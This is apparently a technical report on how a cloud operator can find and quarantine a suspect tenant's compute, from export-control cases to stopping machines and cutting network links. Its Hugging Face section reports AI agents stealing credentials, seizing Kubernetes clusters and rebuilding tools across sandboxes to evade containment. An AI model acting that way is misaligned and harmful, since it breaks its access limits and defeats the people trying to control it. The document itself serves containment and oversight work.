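The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how hard it can be to establish who the final customer is. In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts the supply of American goods to listed organisations. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming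 involved" in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. The finding concerns risk, and the government's document did not identify the chips or their intended recipients.

The US Departments of Commerce and Justice have also confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. According to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026), the investigation followed an inspection of the company and an interview with its chief executive in 2025. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the departments' statement announced no charges. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

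Company records show a financial link between Megaspeed and Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, pledged computer equipment as security to Apex, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The pledge dates from June 2024 and was still active on 11 November 2026. Apex also prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion for computing capacity, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*.

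Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals worth $13.3 billion in total, including a $1.52 billion order involving Apex for 440 systems with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. But Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* notes that the records do not identify the final users or establish that Chinese companies had remote access.

The claim that Alibaba used the chips comes from a *New York Times* investigation. *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, a summary on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, says the newspaper cited five people familiar with the arrangement. They said Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA hardware for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL called the claims "speculative and unsubstantiated" and said it supplies space, electricity, cooling and connections, not computing services. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted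 restricted chips.

If the newspaper's account is correct, YTL would have difficulty carrying out an order against Alibaba. YTL's customer would be Speedmatrix, so YTL could cut the power to Speedmatrix's racks but might have no record of Alibaba's use of them. Speedmatrix would know which machines it had set aside for Alibaba. The newspaper says Alibaba's own customers could use those machines too, in which case only Alibaba might know which customer was running a particular job. An order would have to reach the company whose records were detailed enough to act on.

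Ownership checks might not solve this. Tracing Speedmatrix's owners leads to Megaspeed and then to Swiftdata, a little-known Singapore company. In the records *The Straits Times* found, Alibaba is connected to Speedmatrix as the parent of a creditor. An operator that looked only for parent companies and subsidiaries could therefore miss the connection.

An operator that blocks a parent company by name can't assume it has also blocked the subsidiaries, even when their ownership is clear. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a *New York Times* claim that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of NVIDIA chips for another eight months. NVIDIA has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

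In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates, meaning any company at least half owned by listed companies, counting their shares together. If one listed company held 30 percent of a tenant and another held 25, the rule would cover the tenant. The agency then suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, so an operator would need to check whether it had since extended the suspension.

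A customer can also rent from several providers, none of which can see the others' records. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones to avoid a reporting limit. They suggest that providers estimate how fast a customer can compute as well as how much it has computed, because a customer could start training a model with one provider and finish with another. Traffic in and out of a cluster may also be a sign that machines elsewhere are taking part in the workload, but the operator would need the other provider's help to identify them.

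### What an operator can learn without reading customers' files

Heim and colleagues base their proposals on information that providers mostly already have. Billing records show the type and number of machines and the hours of use. Measurements of power and network traffic show how heavily the machines are used and which of them work together. Some providers also measure activity inside each server, such as how much of a GPU is in use. But providers generally cannot inspect or keep customers' code or training data.

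The operator can calculate a ceiling on a customer's computing from billing records alone by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the time available and an assumed rate of use. If B's 256 ordinary GPUs are H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, they can perform about 2.6 × 10^23 operations in 30 days. No single job on those servers could have used more than that, but the figure doesn't show how many jobs B ran.

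Identifying the kind of job takes more evidence. Large training runs tend to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software used measurements from inside servers to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial cluster, because the researchers mostly ran the test jobs themselves on a small range of hardware. Even with 95 percent accuracy, an operator would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. A customer could also try to hide a training run by changing its pattern of activity, though this would probably slow the run.

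The operator may not have these measurements. If a bare-metal tenant does not give the operator access to the servers' operating systems, the operator has to rely on what it can observe from outside, such as power use and traffic through its switches.

Heim and colleagues therefore consider it highly feasible to cut off an account, but not currently possible to cut off a specific model without seeing the customer's code or data. A regulator that wants a quarantine would do better to name the tenant than to describe the model.

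#### Privacy and constitutional objections

Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that some forms of oversight would violate the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. A cloud company is private, but a court might treat it as the government's agent if it had no reason of its own to monitor a customer. Lu thinks customers have a particularly good claim to privacy when they encrypt their data or use confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data hidden from the cloud company even while a program is using it.

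Lu's other argument is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. She regards code as expression, so a law requiring a provider to write software that decrypts its customers' data would probably be compelled speech. She also objects to making providers judge whether a model is dangerous. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required reports on models with certain harmful capabilities, and she argues that providers might have had to examine customers' data to identify those models.

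Heim and colleagues' approach, published the year before, avoids much of this. They too reject giving providers direct access to customers' code and data. They suggest that customers instead use confidential computing to prove specific facts, such as which safety test they ran, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully validated the technique in commercial use, however. Lu accepts that governments can probably require objective figures, such as the processing power used or the length of a training run. US courts have often given less protection to information that people voluntarily hand to a company, and she thinks this may apply to usage figures but not to encrypted content.

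The boundary between the two kinds of information isn't always clear. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some measurements from inside a server could expose details of the customer's data. A government could also require an operator to collect records that the operator didn't need for its business, which would strengthen the argument that the operator was acting as the government's agent.

These objections have little force against an inventory of one named tenant. The operator needs to know which machines the tenant has, and it already keeps those records for billing and repairs. Encryption doesn't prevent the inventory, because a virtual machine with unreadable memory still appears in the hypervisor's records. The objections matter more if an order describes a type of work and leaves the operator to find out who is doing it.

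### When the list goes out of date

Even an accurate list of what a tenant runs may soon be out of date. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI later said that its models were responsible. The agents were intruders using stolen credentials rather than tenants, but Hugging Face also had to find everything they controlled. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions across "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", which are temporary environments for running code. The agents also moved between several of the company's internal clusters and sent instructions through public internet services.

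Hugging Face found the intrusion hard to contain because the attackers "kept rebuilding" their tools and communication channels across these environments, in the company's words as quoted by Nanos and colleagues. By the time defenders had traced one sandbox, the agents could be working from another. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's later report, the agents took about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of about 160 an hour, though most of the work took place on a single day. At that average rate, an intruder would take about 80 more actions while an operator spent 30 minutes compiling an inventory.

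The attack ended on 13 July, after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face also rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials, though it did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI traced the activity to its own systems on 19 July and then contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled the credentials. Hugging Face could respond without identifying the attacker because it knew which of its own systems were under attack. An operator acting on a government order knows the tenant's name but must still find the systems that tenant is using.

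A tenant with permission to create machines could similarly make an inventory out of date while the operator is compiling it. An automated program in B's account could start a virtual machine, copy its work there and delete the old machine within minutes. The operator would then have a record of the deleted machine but not of its replacement. To complete the list, the operator has to stop B from creating anything new, then check every source again for machines that B started during the first search.

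## Freezing the account and stopping the machines

Stopping tenant B from creating new machines is only the first step of the quarantine. A sensible order for the whole procedure is:

1. Block new resources and automatic restarts.
2. Revoke B's credentials.
3. Cut B's network and storage connections.
4. Stop or pause B's machines.
5. Verify that they have stopped.
6. Hold them in that state until someone with authority decides what happens to them.

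Blocking should come before revoking credentials, because automation can respond to lost credentials by starting machines. During an outage in October 2025, servers in Amazon's Redshift database service could not renew their credentials. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Amazon's own software then tried to replace those servers with new ones. Software of this kind belongs to the operator, so revoking a tenant's credentials doesn't stop it.

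An operator may run several automated programs, such as one that restarts servers that stop responding and another that adds machines when a customer has fewer than it asked for. The operator has to switch these off for the quarantined customer and leave them on for everyone else.

### Whether to cut the network or stop the machines first

Cutting the network before shutting down the servers stops B from attacking other systems, sending out data or receiving instructions. It also preserves the contents of memory, which disappear when a server loses power and may include encryption keys or an intruder's tools.

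The operator has the most reason to cut the network first if it plans an ordinary shutdown, which gives the tenant's operating system time to finish its work. Google Cloud allows most machines up to 120 seconds for this. In that time, a server with a 200-gigabit-per-second frontend connection could send three terabytes, more than enough for the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The site's internet link may be slower than that, but the operator should still not leave a hostile tenant connected for those two minutes.

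Stopping the machines first gives certainty sooner. The operator can confirm that a server is off by checking its power, whereas isolation works only if every boundary holds. Some programs may also react badly when isolation cuts their connection, for example by deleting data.

Speed matters far more if B is attacking someone or copying a model out of the cluster than if the concern is a long training run. Ten more minutes on B's 296 whole GPUs is about 49 GPU-hours, or 0.02 percent of a 30-day run.

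The operator does not have to finish isolating B's machines before stopping them. It could cut B's internet and storage access, which poses most of the immediate danger, and then stop the machines without waiting for changes to the backend fabric. If investigators need the machines' memory, the operator would have to complete the isolation and leave the machines running or paused.

### Revoking credentials

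Closing B's account prevents new logins but may not cancel the access B already has. Many cloud services accept temporary tokens, which are signed digital passes that contain the holder's identity and an expiry time. A service can check the signature without contacting the identity system that issued the token. This is fast, but it does not detect that the operator has since closed the account.

On AWS, a user or program can take on a role, which is a set of permissions, through temporary credentials that can last between 15 minutes and 12 hours. If B's software obtained 12-hour credentials just before the operator disabled its login, they could keep working for nearly 12 more hours.

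The operator can close this gap by making its services check every request against a block on B's account. AWS also lets an administrator reject requests made with credentials issued for a role before a chosen time. Replacing the key that signs the tokens would invalidate B's tokens, but also every other tenant's tokens signed with that key.

Stopping a machine doesn't cancel the credentials stored on it. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, as Nanos and colleagues recount, AI agents tricked a server into returning the credentials held in its memory, then used them to get further into the company's systems. B's software could have sent a storage key to another provider before the quarantine began, so the storage system itself has to reject the key.

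B's staff may also have created login keys inside their bare-metal servers, where the operator can't remove them. Those keys keep working until the operator cuts the servers' network or power.

### Virtual machines

A hypervisor can pause a virtual machine, send it a shutdown signal or force it off. Cloud companies' public documentation mostly covers commands customers use on their own machines, and the operator's staff may have more direct ones.

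#### Pausing

Red Hat's *Suspending a Guest Virtual Machine*, a manual for an older version of its software, describes the pause command as immediate. A paused machine keeps its memory but uses no processor time, and its disk and network activity stop. For a tenant using only ordinary processors, pausing halts the work and preserves the evidence.

In GPU passthrough, the hypervisor gives one virtual machine direct control of a physical GPU. Pausing the virtual machine freezes its CPUs, but the GPU has its own processors and may still have work waiting.

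*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives an idea of how much work can be waiting. In one test, a GPU took about seven seconds to finish a prepared sequence of 96,000 matrix multiplications without synchronising with the ordinary processors in between. The test measured speed, not the effect of a pause, and a program could give a GPU more work than that. Most training jobs would stop soon after a pause, because they need the ordinary processors to load data and launch the next step.

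Whether the hypervisor also stops the GPU depends on the hypervisor's software and the GPU's driver. QEMU is a widely used program for running virtual machines. When a virtual machine stops running, QEMU also changes the state of any attached device that it can move between servers, as its *VFIO device migration* describes. QEMU might not do this for a device without migration support.

Even with support, a pause can come at the wrong time. Jiang (2021), an engineer at Huawei, reported that QEMU could pause a machine's processors while an attached device was still transferring data to or from memory, and that the device then could not change state. The report covered only one way of sharing memory, and later versions of QEMU may behave differently.

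A directly attached network adapter on the backend fabric may also be able to answer another server's request to read memory without involving the paused processors. The operator should therefore cut the adapter's connection before relying on a pause to isolate the machine.

Saving a paused machine to disk is a separate operation and often isn't available for machines with GPUs. In *Saving/restoring VFIO VMs*, O'Callaghan (2017) found that his software would not save a machine with an attached GPU. Google Cloud, at least, still has this limit. According to *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*, it can't suspend machines with GPUs or TPUs (Google's own AI chips). Google's suspend command also begins by signalling the tenant's operating system, so it would be a poor choice against a hostile tenant even without this limit.

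Suspension has more support on virtual GPUs, which the operator's software manages for the tenant. NVIDIA's *Suspend-Resume* says that all GPUs that support virtual GPUs can suspend and resume, although compatibility depends on the hypervisor and software versions.

The operator can try to pause B's virtual machine and then check whether its GPUs have gone idle. If they are still running, the operator has to choose between preserving the memory and ending the computation.

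#### Stopping and forcing off

An ordinary stop signals the tenant's operating system to shut down. Google Cloud allows up to 120 seconds for this, or 30 seconds on discounted machines that Google can reclaim at short notice, and then switches the machine off. If the customer has enabled the graceful shutdown feature, a further waiting period precedes the 120 seconds. An operator acting against B would want to end that period manually and skip the operating system's shutdown.

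In July 2025, Amazon added an option to skip the operating system shutdown on EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. AWS's *Amazon EC2 now supports skipping the operating system shutdown* (2025) presents the option as a way to recover applications faster, but skipping the shutdown also avoids warning a hostile tenant.

Despite its name, a "force stop" first attempts an ordinary stop, according to AWS's *Methods for stopping an instance*, so the tenant's operating system may still get time to run its shutdown programs. To avoid this, the operator must combine the force option with the option to skip the shutdown. Skipping the shutdown can corrupt files or lose data not yet written to disk. AWS also warns that in rare cases a forced stop results in writes to shared storage after the machine has stopped, which is a reason to cut the storage connection too.

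libvirt, a common tool for controlling hypervisors, has a forced power-off command called "destroy". Despite its name, the command keeps the machine's disks. Berrange, in *what does "virsh destroy" really*, compares it to pulling out a power plug and says that modern operating systems usually recover well.

Even a forced stop can get stuck. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon EC2 instance stop issues* tells customers to ask for help if a machine has not stopped after 10 minutes. If a machine gets stuck while the customer is deleting it, AWS says it will force the deletion "within a few hours".

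Unverified customer reports on Amazon's support forum describe worse problems. Timm (2026) wrote in *EC2 Instance Stuck in "Stopping" State after AWS Issue Last Night (MST)* that both ordinary and forced stops had failed. Another thread, *EC2 instance stuck in shutting down state for over 72 hours*, describes repeated forced commands that had no effect. AWS says faulty hardware is usually the cause, so these machines may have stopped computing long before their status changed. The operator would have to check the physical server to find out.

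Google does not let customers stop machines with its TPUs, so these need a different command. Resetting one only restarts it. The customer can delete it instead, but Google then deletes the attached resources within seconds, so anyone who wants the disks as evidence has to copy them first.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which it groups into units called pods. A workload running in pods is harder to stop by deletion than a virtual machine, because Kubernetes replaces missing pods. The customer specifies how many copies of a program to run, and a program called a controller compares that number with the pods that exist. If B has asked for eight pods and the operator deletes one, the controller creates another, usually within seconds.

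The operator should therefore block new pods before deleting old ones. Every request to create a pod passes through a stage called admission, where Kubernetes can reject it. An admission rule can block all new pods in B's part of the cluster, and a quota of zero has a similar effect. Neither measure stops existing pods, so the operator must also set B's requested number of copies to zero and suspend its batch jobs. If other software keeps restoring B's old settings, the admission rule still prevents new pods from starting.

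Operators commonly remove existing pods by evicting or deleting them. Eviction is subject to a disruption budget, a setting that limits how many pods can be unavailable at once. A customer can set the budget so that Kubernetes blocks every eviction. Deletion bypasses the budget, so it is better for a quarantine. By default, a deleted pod gets 30 seconds to shut down. The customer can set a longer period, but the operator can override it in the delete command.

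When an operator force-deletes a pod, Kubernetes removes it from its records without waiting for the server to confirm that the container has stopped. If the server has lost contact with the control plane, the container may keep running after the pod's record is gone. The operator should check the server, or switch it off if no other tenant uses it.

This assumes that B doesn't administer the Kubernetes cluster, because an administrator can remove the admission rule or change the quota. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents gained administrator rights over several Kubernetes clusters within 13 hours, according to Nanos and colleagues. At least one of those clusters had no admission policy to reject pods with special privileges. If B runs Kubernetes on its own 32 servers, the operator should ignore B's Kubernetes and treat the servers as bare metal.

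### Bare metal

The operator may be unable to log in to B's bare-metal servers, so it has to switch them off through their BMCs.

NVIDIA's software for managing bare-metal servers does not depend on the tenant's cooperation. One of its design principles is that "the machine is untrustworthy", and it sets no requirements for the tenant's operating system. NVIDIA's *BMC and out of band setup* explains that the software controls servers through Redfish, a standard set of commands for BMCs that includes powering on, powering off and resetting. One Redfish command requests an operating system shutdown, and another forces the power off. Against a hostile tenant, the operator would force the power off, because an administrator can configure a server to ignore a shutdown request.

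Switching off B's 32 whole servers and nine rack trays takes 41 commands. If each command had a 99 percent chance of working, and failures were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one machine stayed on after the first attempt. The operator should expect to need its fallback even when the equipment is working normally.

The operator must send a separate power command to each of B's trays. Version 0.8 of NVIDIA's software added power control for entire racks, which would save time if B had the whole rack, but here it would also switch off tenant D's half.

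A tenant with access to a server's BMC and its password might turn the server back on, or change the password so that the operator can't turn it off. Nanos and colleagues found that some neoclouds had left their management networks open.

If a BMC does not respond, the operator can cut power at the rack, provided the rack's power strips have remotely controlled outlets. Otherwise someone has to unplug the server by hand. A large GPU server has several power supplies, so unplugging only one may leave it running.

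### Workloads that the operator cannot read

Confidential computing hides a virtual machine's memory from the operator, but the operator can still stop the machine. In the systems that Yin and Wang tested, the tenant relied on Intel's processors and NVIDIA's GPUs to protect its data, but the operator's software still launched the virtual machines, assigned their GPUs and controlled the switches that connected them.

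The operator's hypervisor also controls when a virtual machine runs, so it can stop scheduling the machine or terminate it. Cutting the power also works, regardless of encryption. Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors with this encryption, designed it to protect data from being read or altered. They do not promise that a machine will keep running if the operator is hostile.

Encryption makes the stopped machine less useful to investigators. The operator can't read its memory, and its disks may stay locked unless the tenant supplies a key. Google Cloud's *暫停或恢復 Compute Engine 執行個體*, the Chinese version of its instructions for suspending machines, lists confidential virtual machines among those that customers cannot suspend. If the quarantine was a mistake, the operator may need the tenant's help to restart the machine, because some tenants release their keys only after checking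 that the software is unchanged.

Operators will probably see more confidential workloads, because the protection barely slows some kinds of work. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8 percent of normal speed on an NVIDIA B300 GPU. Language model serving lost 13 to 27 percent of its throughput, mainly because data moved more slowly between the virtual machine and the GPU. These results come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

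### How long each action takes

The times that cloud companies publish are mostly allowances and advice, not measurements of how long a command usually takes.

| Action | Published time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a virtual machine | "Immediate" (Red Hat) | Ordinary processors; an attached GPU may continue |
| Ordinary stop on Google Cloud | Up to 120 seconds, or 30 on some discounted machines, plus a few seconds (Google Cloud) | The tenant's shutdown, excluding any extra period the tenant has enabled |
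| Forced stop on EC2 | Ask for help after 10 minutes (AWS) | Advice to customers, not a guaranteed limit |
| Forced deletion of a stuck EC2 machine | "Within a few hours" (AWS) | Amazon's automatic fallback |
| Delete a Kubernetes pod | 30 seconds by default | Time for the program to shut down; the operator can shorten it |
| Expiry of an AWS role's temporary credentials | 15 minutes to 12 hours | The period set when AWS issues them |

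The table leaves out BMC power-off because how long it takes depends on the server model, its firmware and how many commands the operator sends at once. An operator would have to measure it on its own machines, including the time its staff need to find the right BMC addresses and get approval.

### When the control plane fails

A stop command usually passes through the control plane, but the workload doesn't need the control plane to keep running. Cloud companies design their systems this way deliberately. AWS's *Static stability* explains that control planes are more likely to fail than the systems that do the customers' work, so Amazon keeps those systems running on their existing settings when the control plane fails. Once launched, an EC2 machine can keep running, and start again after a reboot, without a control-plane command.

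This protects ordinary customers from outages, but it also leaves a dangerous workload running if the control plane fails. Crashing B's machine from inside would not reliably replace a stop command, because the machine could reboot and resume the workload.

The outage that began at Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres at 11:48 pm on 19 October 2025 shows how this can happen. A fault made DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use, unreachable. AWS reports that EC2 machines already running stayed healthy throughout.

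The system that manages EC2's physical servers could no longer complete its regular checks, and its leases, the temporary registrations it holds for each server, began to expire. Once a server's lease expired, the machines on it could not change state until the server got a new one. Amazon does not mention stop commands specifically, but stopping is a change of state, so stop commands probably failed on the affected servers. Some state changes still succeeded, since Amazon also mentions machines that terminated during the event.

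Amazon restored the database at 2:25 am, but so many servers then needed leases that the management system became overloaded. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this and did not restore all the leases until 5:28 am, five hours and 40 minutes after the outage began.

On 2 February 2026, a fault disrupted the management of virtual machines in multiple regions of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for about six and a half hours. Microsoft's notice from that day, reproduced in Starburst's *Several Galaxy accounts are having issues to start clusters on Azure* (2026), lists "start, stop" among the operations returning errors. Microsoft's later review mentions no interruption to virtual machines that were already running.

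According to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, the cause was an automated process meant to block anonymous access to certain storage accounts. Because of bad data, it also blocked anonymous access to accounts that virtual machines needed for setup and management. When Microsoft restored access, the backlog of requests overloaded the service that issues identity tokens in two regions, causing almost six more hours of failures. A quarantine could cause similar trouble if it relied on an inaccurate list, or if its software kept resending hundreds of failed commands.

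Azure had at least two other failures involving stop commands in September 2025. Workspot's *Failure in Azure East US and East US2 region* (2025) quotes a Microsoft summary of one that lasted more than nine and a half hours in part of the eastern United States. Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* quotes a Microsoft summary of another that lasted 45 minutes in western Europe. Microsoft reported that customers received errors or failures in both cases, but this does not establish that every command failed or that Microsoft's staff had no other way to stop a machine.

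Ten hours of failure a year would make a region's stop commands unavailable about 0.1 percent of the time. The commands could be more likely to fail during an emergency, because an intruder might attack the control plane or the emergency response might overload it. The 0.1 percent rate therefore seems acceptable only if emergencies and outages coincide by chance.

#### Why cutting the network may fail too

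An operator that cannot stop a machine might try to isolate it, but network changes often depend on a control plane as well. AWS warns that during an EC2 control-plane failure, a physical server might not receive a new firewall rule. Existing traffic would continue under the old rules.

Microsoft had a related failure on 30 September 2026. A later edition of its *Azure status history* reports that customers had intermittent trouble managing Azure Firewall and several other network services for almost six hours. Some network gateways could not retrieve their settings and lost their connections. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last settings known to work and reconnected.

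That recovery helped customers but could undo a quarantine. If a gateway had stored its settings before the operator blocked B, loading them might reconnect B without anyone ordering it. The operator should check that the stored settings include the block.

#### A route that does not need the control plane

The operator needs at least one way to stop B that works when the operator's normal software doesn't. Staff could give commands directly to the hypervisor on each server, or use the BMCs over a separate management network. If both methods fail, staff can cut the power at the rack.

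These routes are independent only if the tools and passwords they use are independent too. During the October 2025 outage, AWS lost some of its internal tools and did not repair key ones until 1:15 am, almost an hour and a half after the outage began. Customers couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours, so anyone with a stuck machine would have struggled to follow Amazon's advice to ask for help.

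BMC passwords can be a similar weak point. NVIDIA's installation process for its bare-metal software includes Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. If an operator keeps its only copy of the BMC passwords in such a program, a failure there could lock staff out of every server at once. With a sealed offline copy and a printed list of B's servers and their rack positions, staff could continue without the program.

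### Checking the result and holding it

The control plane's database may list a machine as "stopped" while it is still running. The operator should compare the entry with evidence from the hardware, such as the power state that the BMC reports, the electricity reading at the rack and the traffic on the machine's network ports. A server that is off still draws a little power for its BMC but should send no traffic over the backend fabric. The operator must check B's virtual machine and MIG instances individually, because their host servers are still running for other tenants.

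The operator then has to repeat its search for B's machines, because a command B gave before the freeze may have been waiting in a queue, and a server under repair during the first search may have come back into service. It should search again after the longest-lived token has expired, at least if any service still accepts such tokens.

Holding the machines means keeping them assigned to B even though B can't use them. NVIDIA's software erases servers between tenants, so returning B's servers to the pool could destroy evidence, or B's work if the suspicion was wrong. Stopping a virtual machine can also lose data. On EC2, stopping one keeps the data on network storage volumes but loses the data on the physical server's local drives.

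Automatic deadlines are another danger. Google keeps a suspended machine for up to 60 days, then terminates it and discards the saved memory. Google's accidental deletion of UniSuper's private cloud showed that the operator has to find such timers before they run out.

If B stopped paying during a hold, the operator would lose about $14,000 a day in rent on B's 296 idle GPUs, at two dollars per GPU-hour. This gives the operator a reason to press for a quick decision, or to release the servers before investigators have finished.

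Restarting the machines may take longer than stopping them. After a power failure at one of Microsoft's data centres in the western United States in February 2026, the company restored all the power by 11:29 on the first morning but did not finish recovering the servers until 23:30. Microsoft also lost storage, so recovery should be easier for B. Even so, an operator that has forced off 41 machines should restart them in small groups and expect some to need repair.

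## Cutting the tenant's network and storage connections

To isolate tenant B, the operator has to cut its connections on a frontend network, a backend fabric and a storage system that other tenants are still using. B has a different identifier on each, and a different device enforces each cut. The operator must handle already open connections separately, because some can remain open after the change meant to end them.

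### The frontend network

On Ethernet, operators separate tenants mainly by giving each one its own routing table, known as a VRF (virtual routing and forwarding instance). A routing table lists the destinations a device can send packets to. If tenant B's table has no entry for tenant C's machines, the device drops any packet B addresses to them.

The tenants' packets still travel over the same cables, so each device needs a way to match a packet to the right table. Many operators use VXLAN for this. The device where B's packet enters the network wraps it in a second packet, which carries the number of B's virtual network. The device at the other end removes the wrapper and uses that number to find B's table.

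The device that adds the number may be a switch, a DPU or the server itself. If it's a switch, the operator removes the ports connected to B's servers from B's virtual network. This works with any bare-metal server, but the switch probably serves other tenants too, and a mistyped port number could disconnect C. NVIDIA points out that with DPUs, the operator can separate tenants without changing the switch configuration.

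Software on the server can do the same job. Netris describes this option mainly for shared servers that run the operator's own services. It would be useless on B's 32 bare-metal servers, because B has administrator rights and could turn it off.

A DPU protects the boundary only when it runs in the right mode. Netris explains that a DPU in its simplest mode behaves like an ordinary network card, while "zero-trust" mode prevents the server's administrator from managing the DPU through the server. NVIDIA recommends managing DPUs in this mode over a separate network and treating the server as untrusted.

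#### How a DPU receives the change

NVIDIA's *DPU Configuration* explains that in the company's software for bare-metal clouds, a program on each DPU requests its settings from the central controller, applies them and reports their version number. For 30 seconds after any change, the DPU reports itself as unhealthy while it checks that the new settings work. The tenant may lose its connections sooner, but the operator has to wait at least 30 seconds to confirm it.

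If a DPU can't reach the controller, it keeps its last settings. This preserves a quarantine that is already in place, but a DPU that loses contact just before the quarantine will leave B connected.

If the DPU does reach the controller but the controller has no record of the server, the DPU isolates the server. An operator could therefore isolate B's servers by deleting them from the database, but it would lose records it needs to hold the machines for B and reconnect them later.

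#### Filters and open connections

Tenants can usually restrict their own traffic with security groups, which are lists of rules about who may connect to a machine. Security groups are a poor way to quarantine a tenant that controls them. NVIDIA's *Network Security Groups* describes a system in which a group attached to one machine replaces the group attached to the whole virtual network. If the operator attached a block-all group to B's network, it would not apply to any machine that had its own group.

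The operator's own rules take precedence over B's, but they apply to every tenant at the site, and changing them requires restarting the control server. The software also has a built-in quarantine policy that restricts a single server without first removing it from the tenant's networks. Operators can't edit this policy, and it replaces their site-wide rules on that server, so they should find out what it blocks before they need it.

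A new blocking rule may not end connections that are already open. A stateless filter checks every packet against the current rules, so the block applies immediately, but a stateful filter tracks the connections it has allowed and may keep passing their packets. On Amazon's EC2, for example, an open connection can outlast the security-group rule that allowed it. AWS advises customers who need to cut connections immediately to use a separate, stateless filter.

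Removing B's routes stops the packets regardless of any connection state a filter has stored. It doesn't close the connections, so the machines at both ends keep trying to send data. Linux keeps trying for about 15 minutes by default, and a file transfer can resume if the route returns in that time. That helps if the operator has cut off the wrong customer, but an accidental routing change could also restart B's transfer.

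### The InfiniBand fabric

The example cluster's backend fabric is InfiniBand, which separates tenants with a 16-bit partition key (P_Key). Fifteen bits identify the partition, which leaves the operator 32,766 numbers to assign after excluding zero and the number reserved for the default partition. The remaining bit shows whether an adapter is a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with every member of their partition, but limited members can't communicate with each other.

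An adapter's membership depends on its GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier. B's whole servers and its half of the rack have a total of 292 backend adapters, and its virtual machine may have a few more. The subnet manager, which configures the fabric, writes the permitted keys into a table on each adapter. If the operator has enabled it, the subnet manager also writes them into a table on the switch port connected to the adapter.

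The operator gives its commands through UFM, NVIDIA's management software for InfiniBand. NVIDIA's *PKey GUIDs Rest API* provides one command to remove listed GUIDs from a partition and another to delete the partition. Either would cut B's adapters off from each other, but the operator should first save the member list, which it will need to reconnect B. If the cluster uses SHARP, a feature that lets switches combine results from several GPUs, the operator should also check that B's reservation has ended.

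A successful reply from UFM doesn't mean that every adapter has changed. NVIDIA's *RAMP Plugin PKeys REST API* describes a separate command that monitors the removal by querying the fabric, and waits 30 seconds by default.

The operator could also make B's adapters limited members and add an investigator's machine as a full member. B's servers could then exchange data with that machine but not with each other. UFM supports this because it can set membership separately for each adapter.

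#### Whether removal breaks existing connections

Removing B's membership should stop traffic on its existing connections and prevent new ones. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, every packet except those that manage the fabric carries a P_Key. Adapters and switches check this key and discard packets whose key doesn't match.

Once the subnet manager has removed B's key, the next packet on an open connection should fail the check. RDMAmojo's *Partition Key (P_Key)* (2014), a guide for programmers, explains that each end of a connection stores only a position in the adapter's key table, and that the values in the table can change while a program is running.

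Oracle, which rents out InfiniBand clusters, uses the same mechanism. When a customer gives up a server, Oracle removes the server's GUIDs from the customer's partition, so it can no longer communicate with the rest of the cluster. Because Oracle's example involves a server being returned, an operator should still test the removal on its own equipment during a running job.

The connection fails gradually. RDMAmojo notes that the receiving adapter silently drops packets with a mismatched key and leaves its end of the connection unchanged. The sender waits for an acknowledgement, retries and eventually returns an error. NVIDIA's *Events* lists this error as the result of a receiver that doesn't respond. If the operator restores the key before the error occurs, the connection may continue.

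Changing the table can also disturb the wrong connection. In *fix pkey change handling and remove the cahce*, Levy and Etigin describe a Linux driver that looked up its key's position in the table only once. If the subnet manager later rearranged the table, the driver could use the wrong key. Their patch addressed that driver, but an operator should be careful with any adapter that belongs to several partitions.

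#### The default partition

Every adapter also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach it. B therefore remains in the default partition after the operator removes B from its own partition.

This is harmless if B is a limited member of the default partition. B's adapters can then reach the subnet manager, which is a full member, but they can't reach each other or C's adapters. If B's adapters are full members, B's software could reconnect through the default partition and might also reach other tenants.

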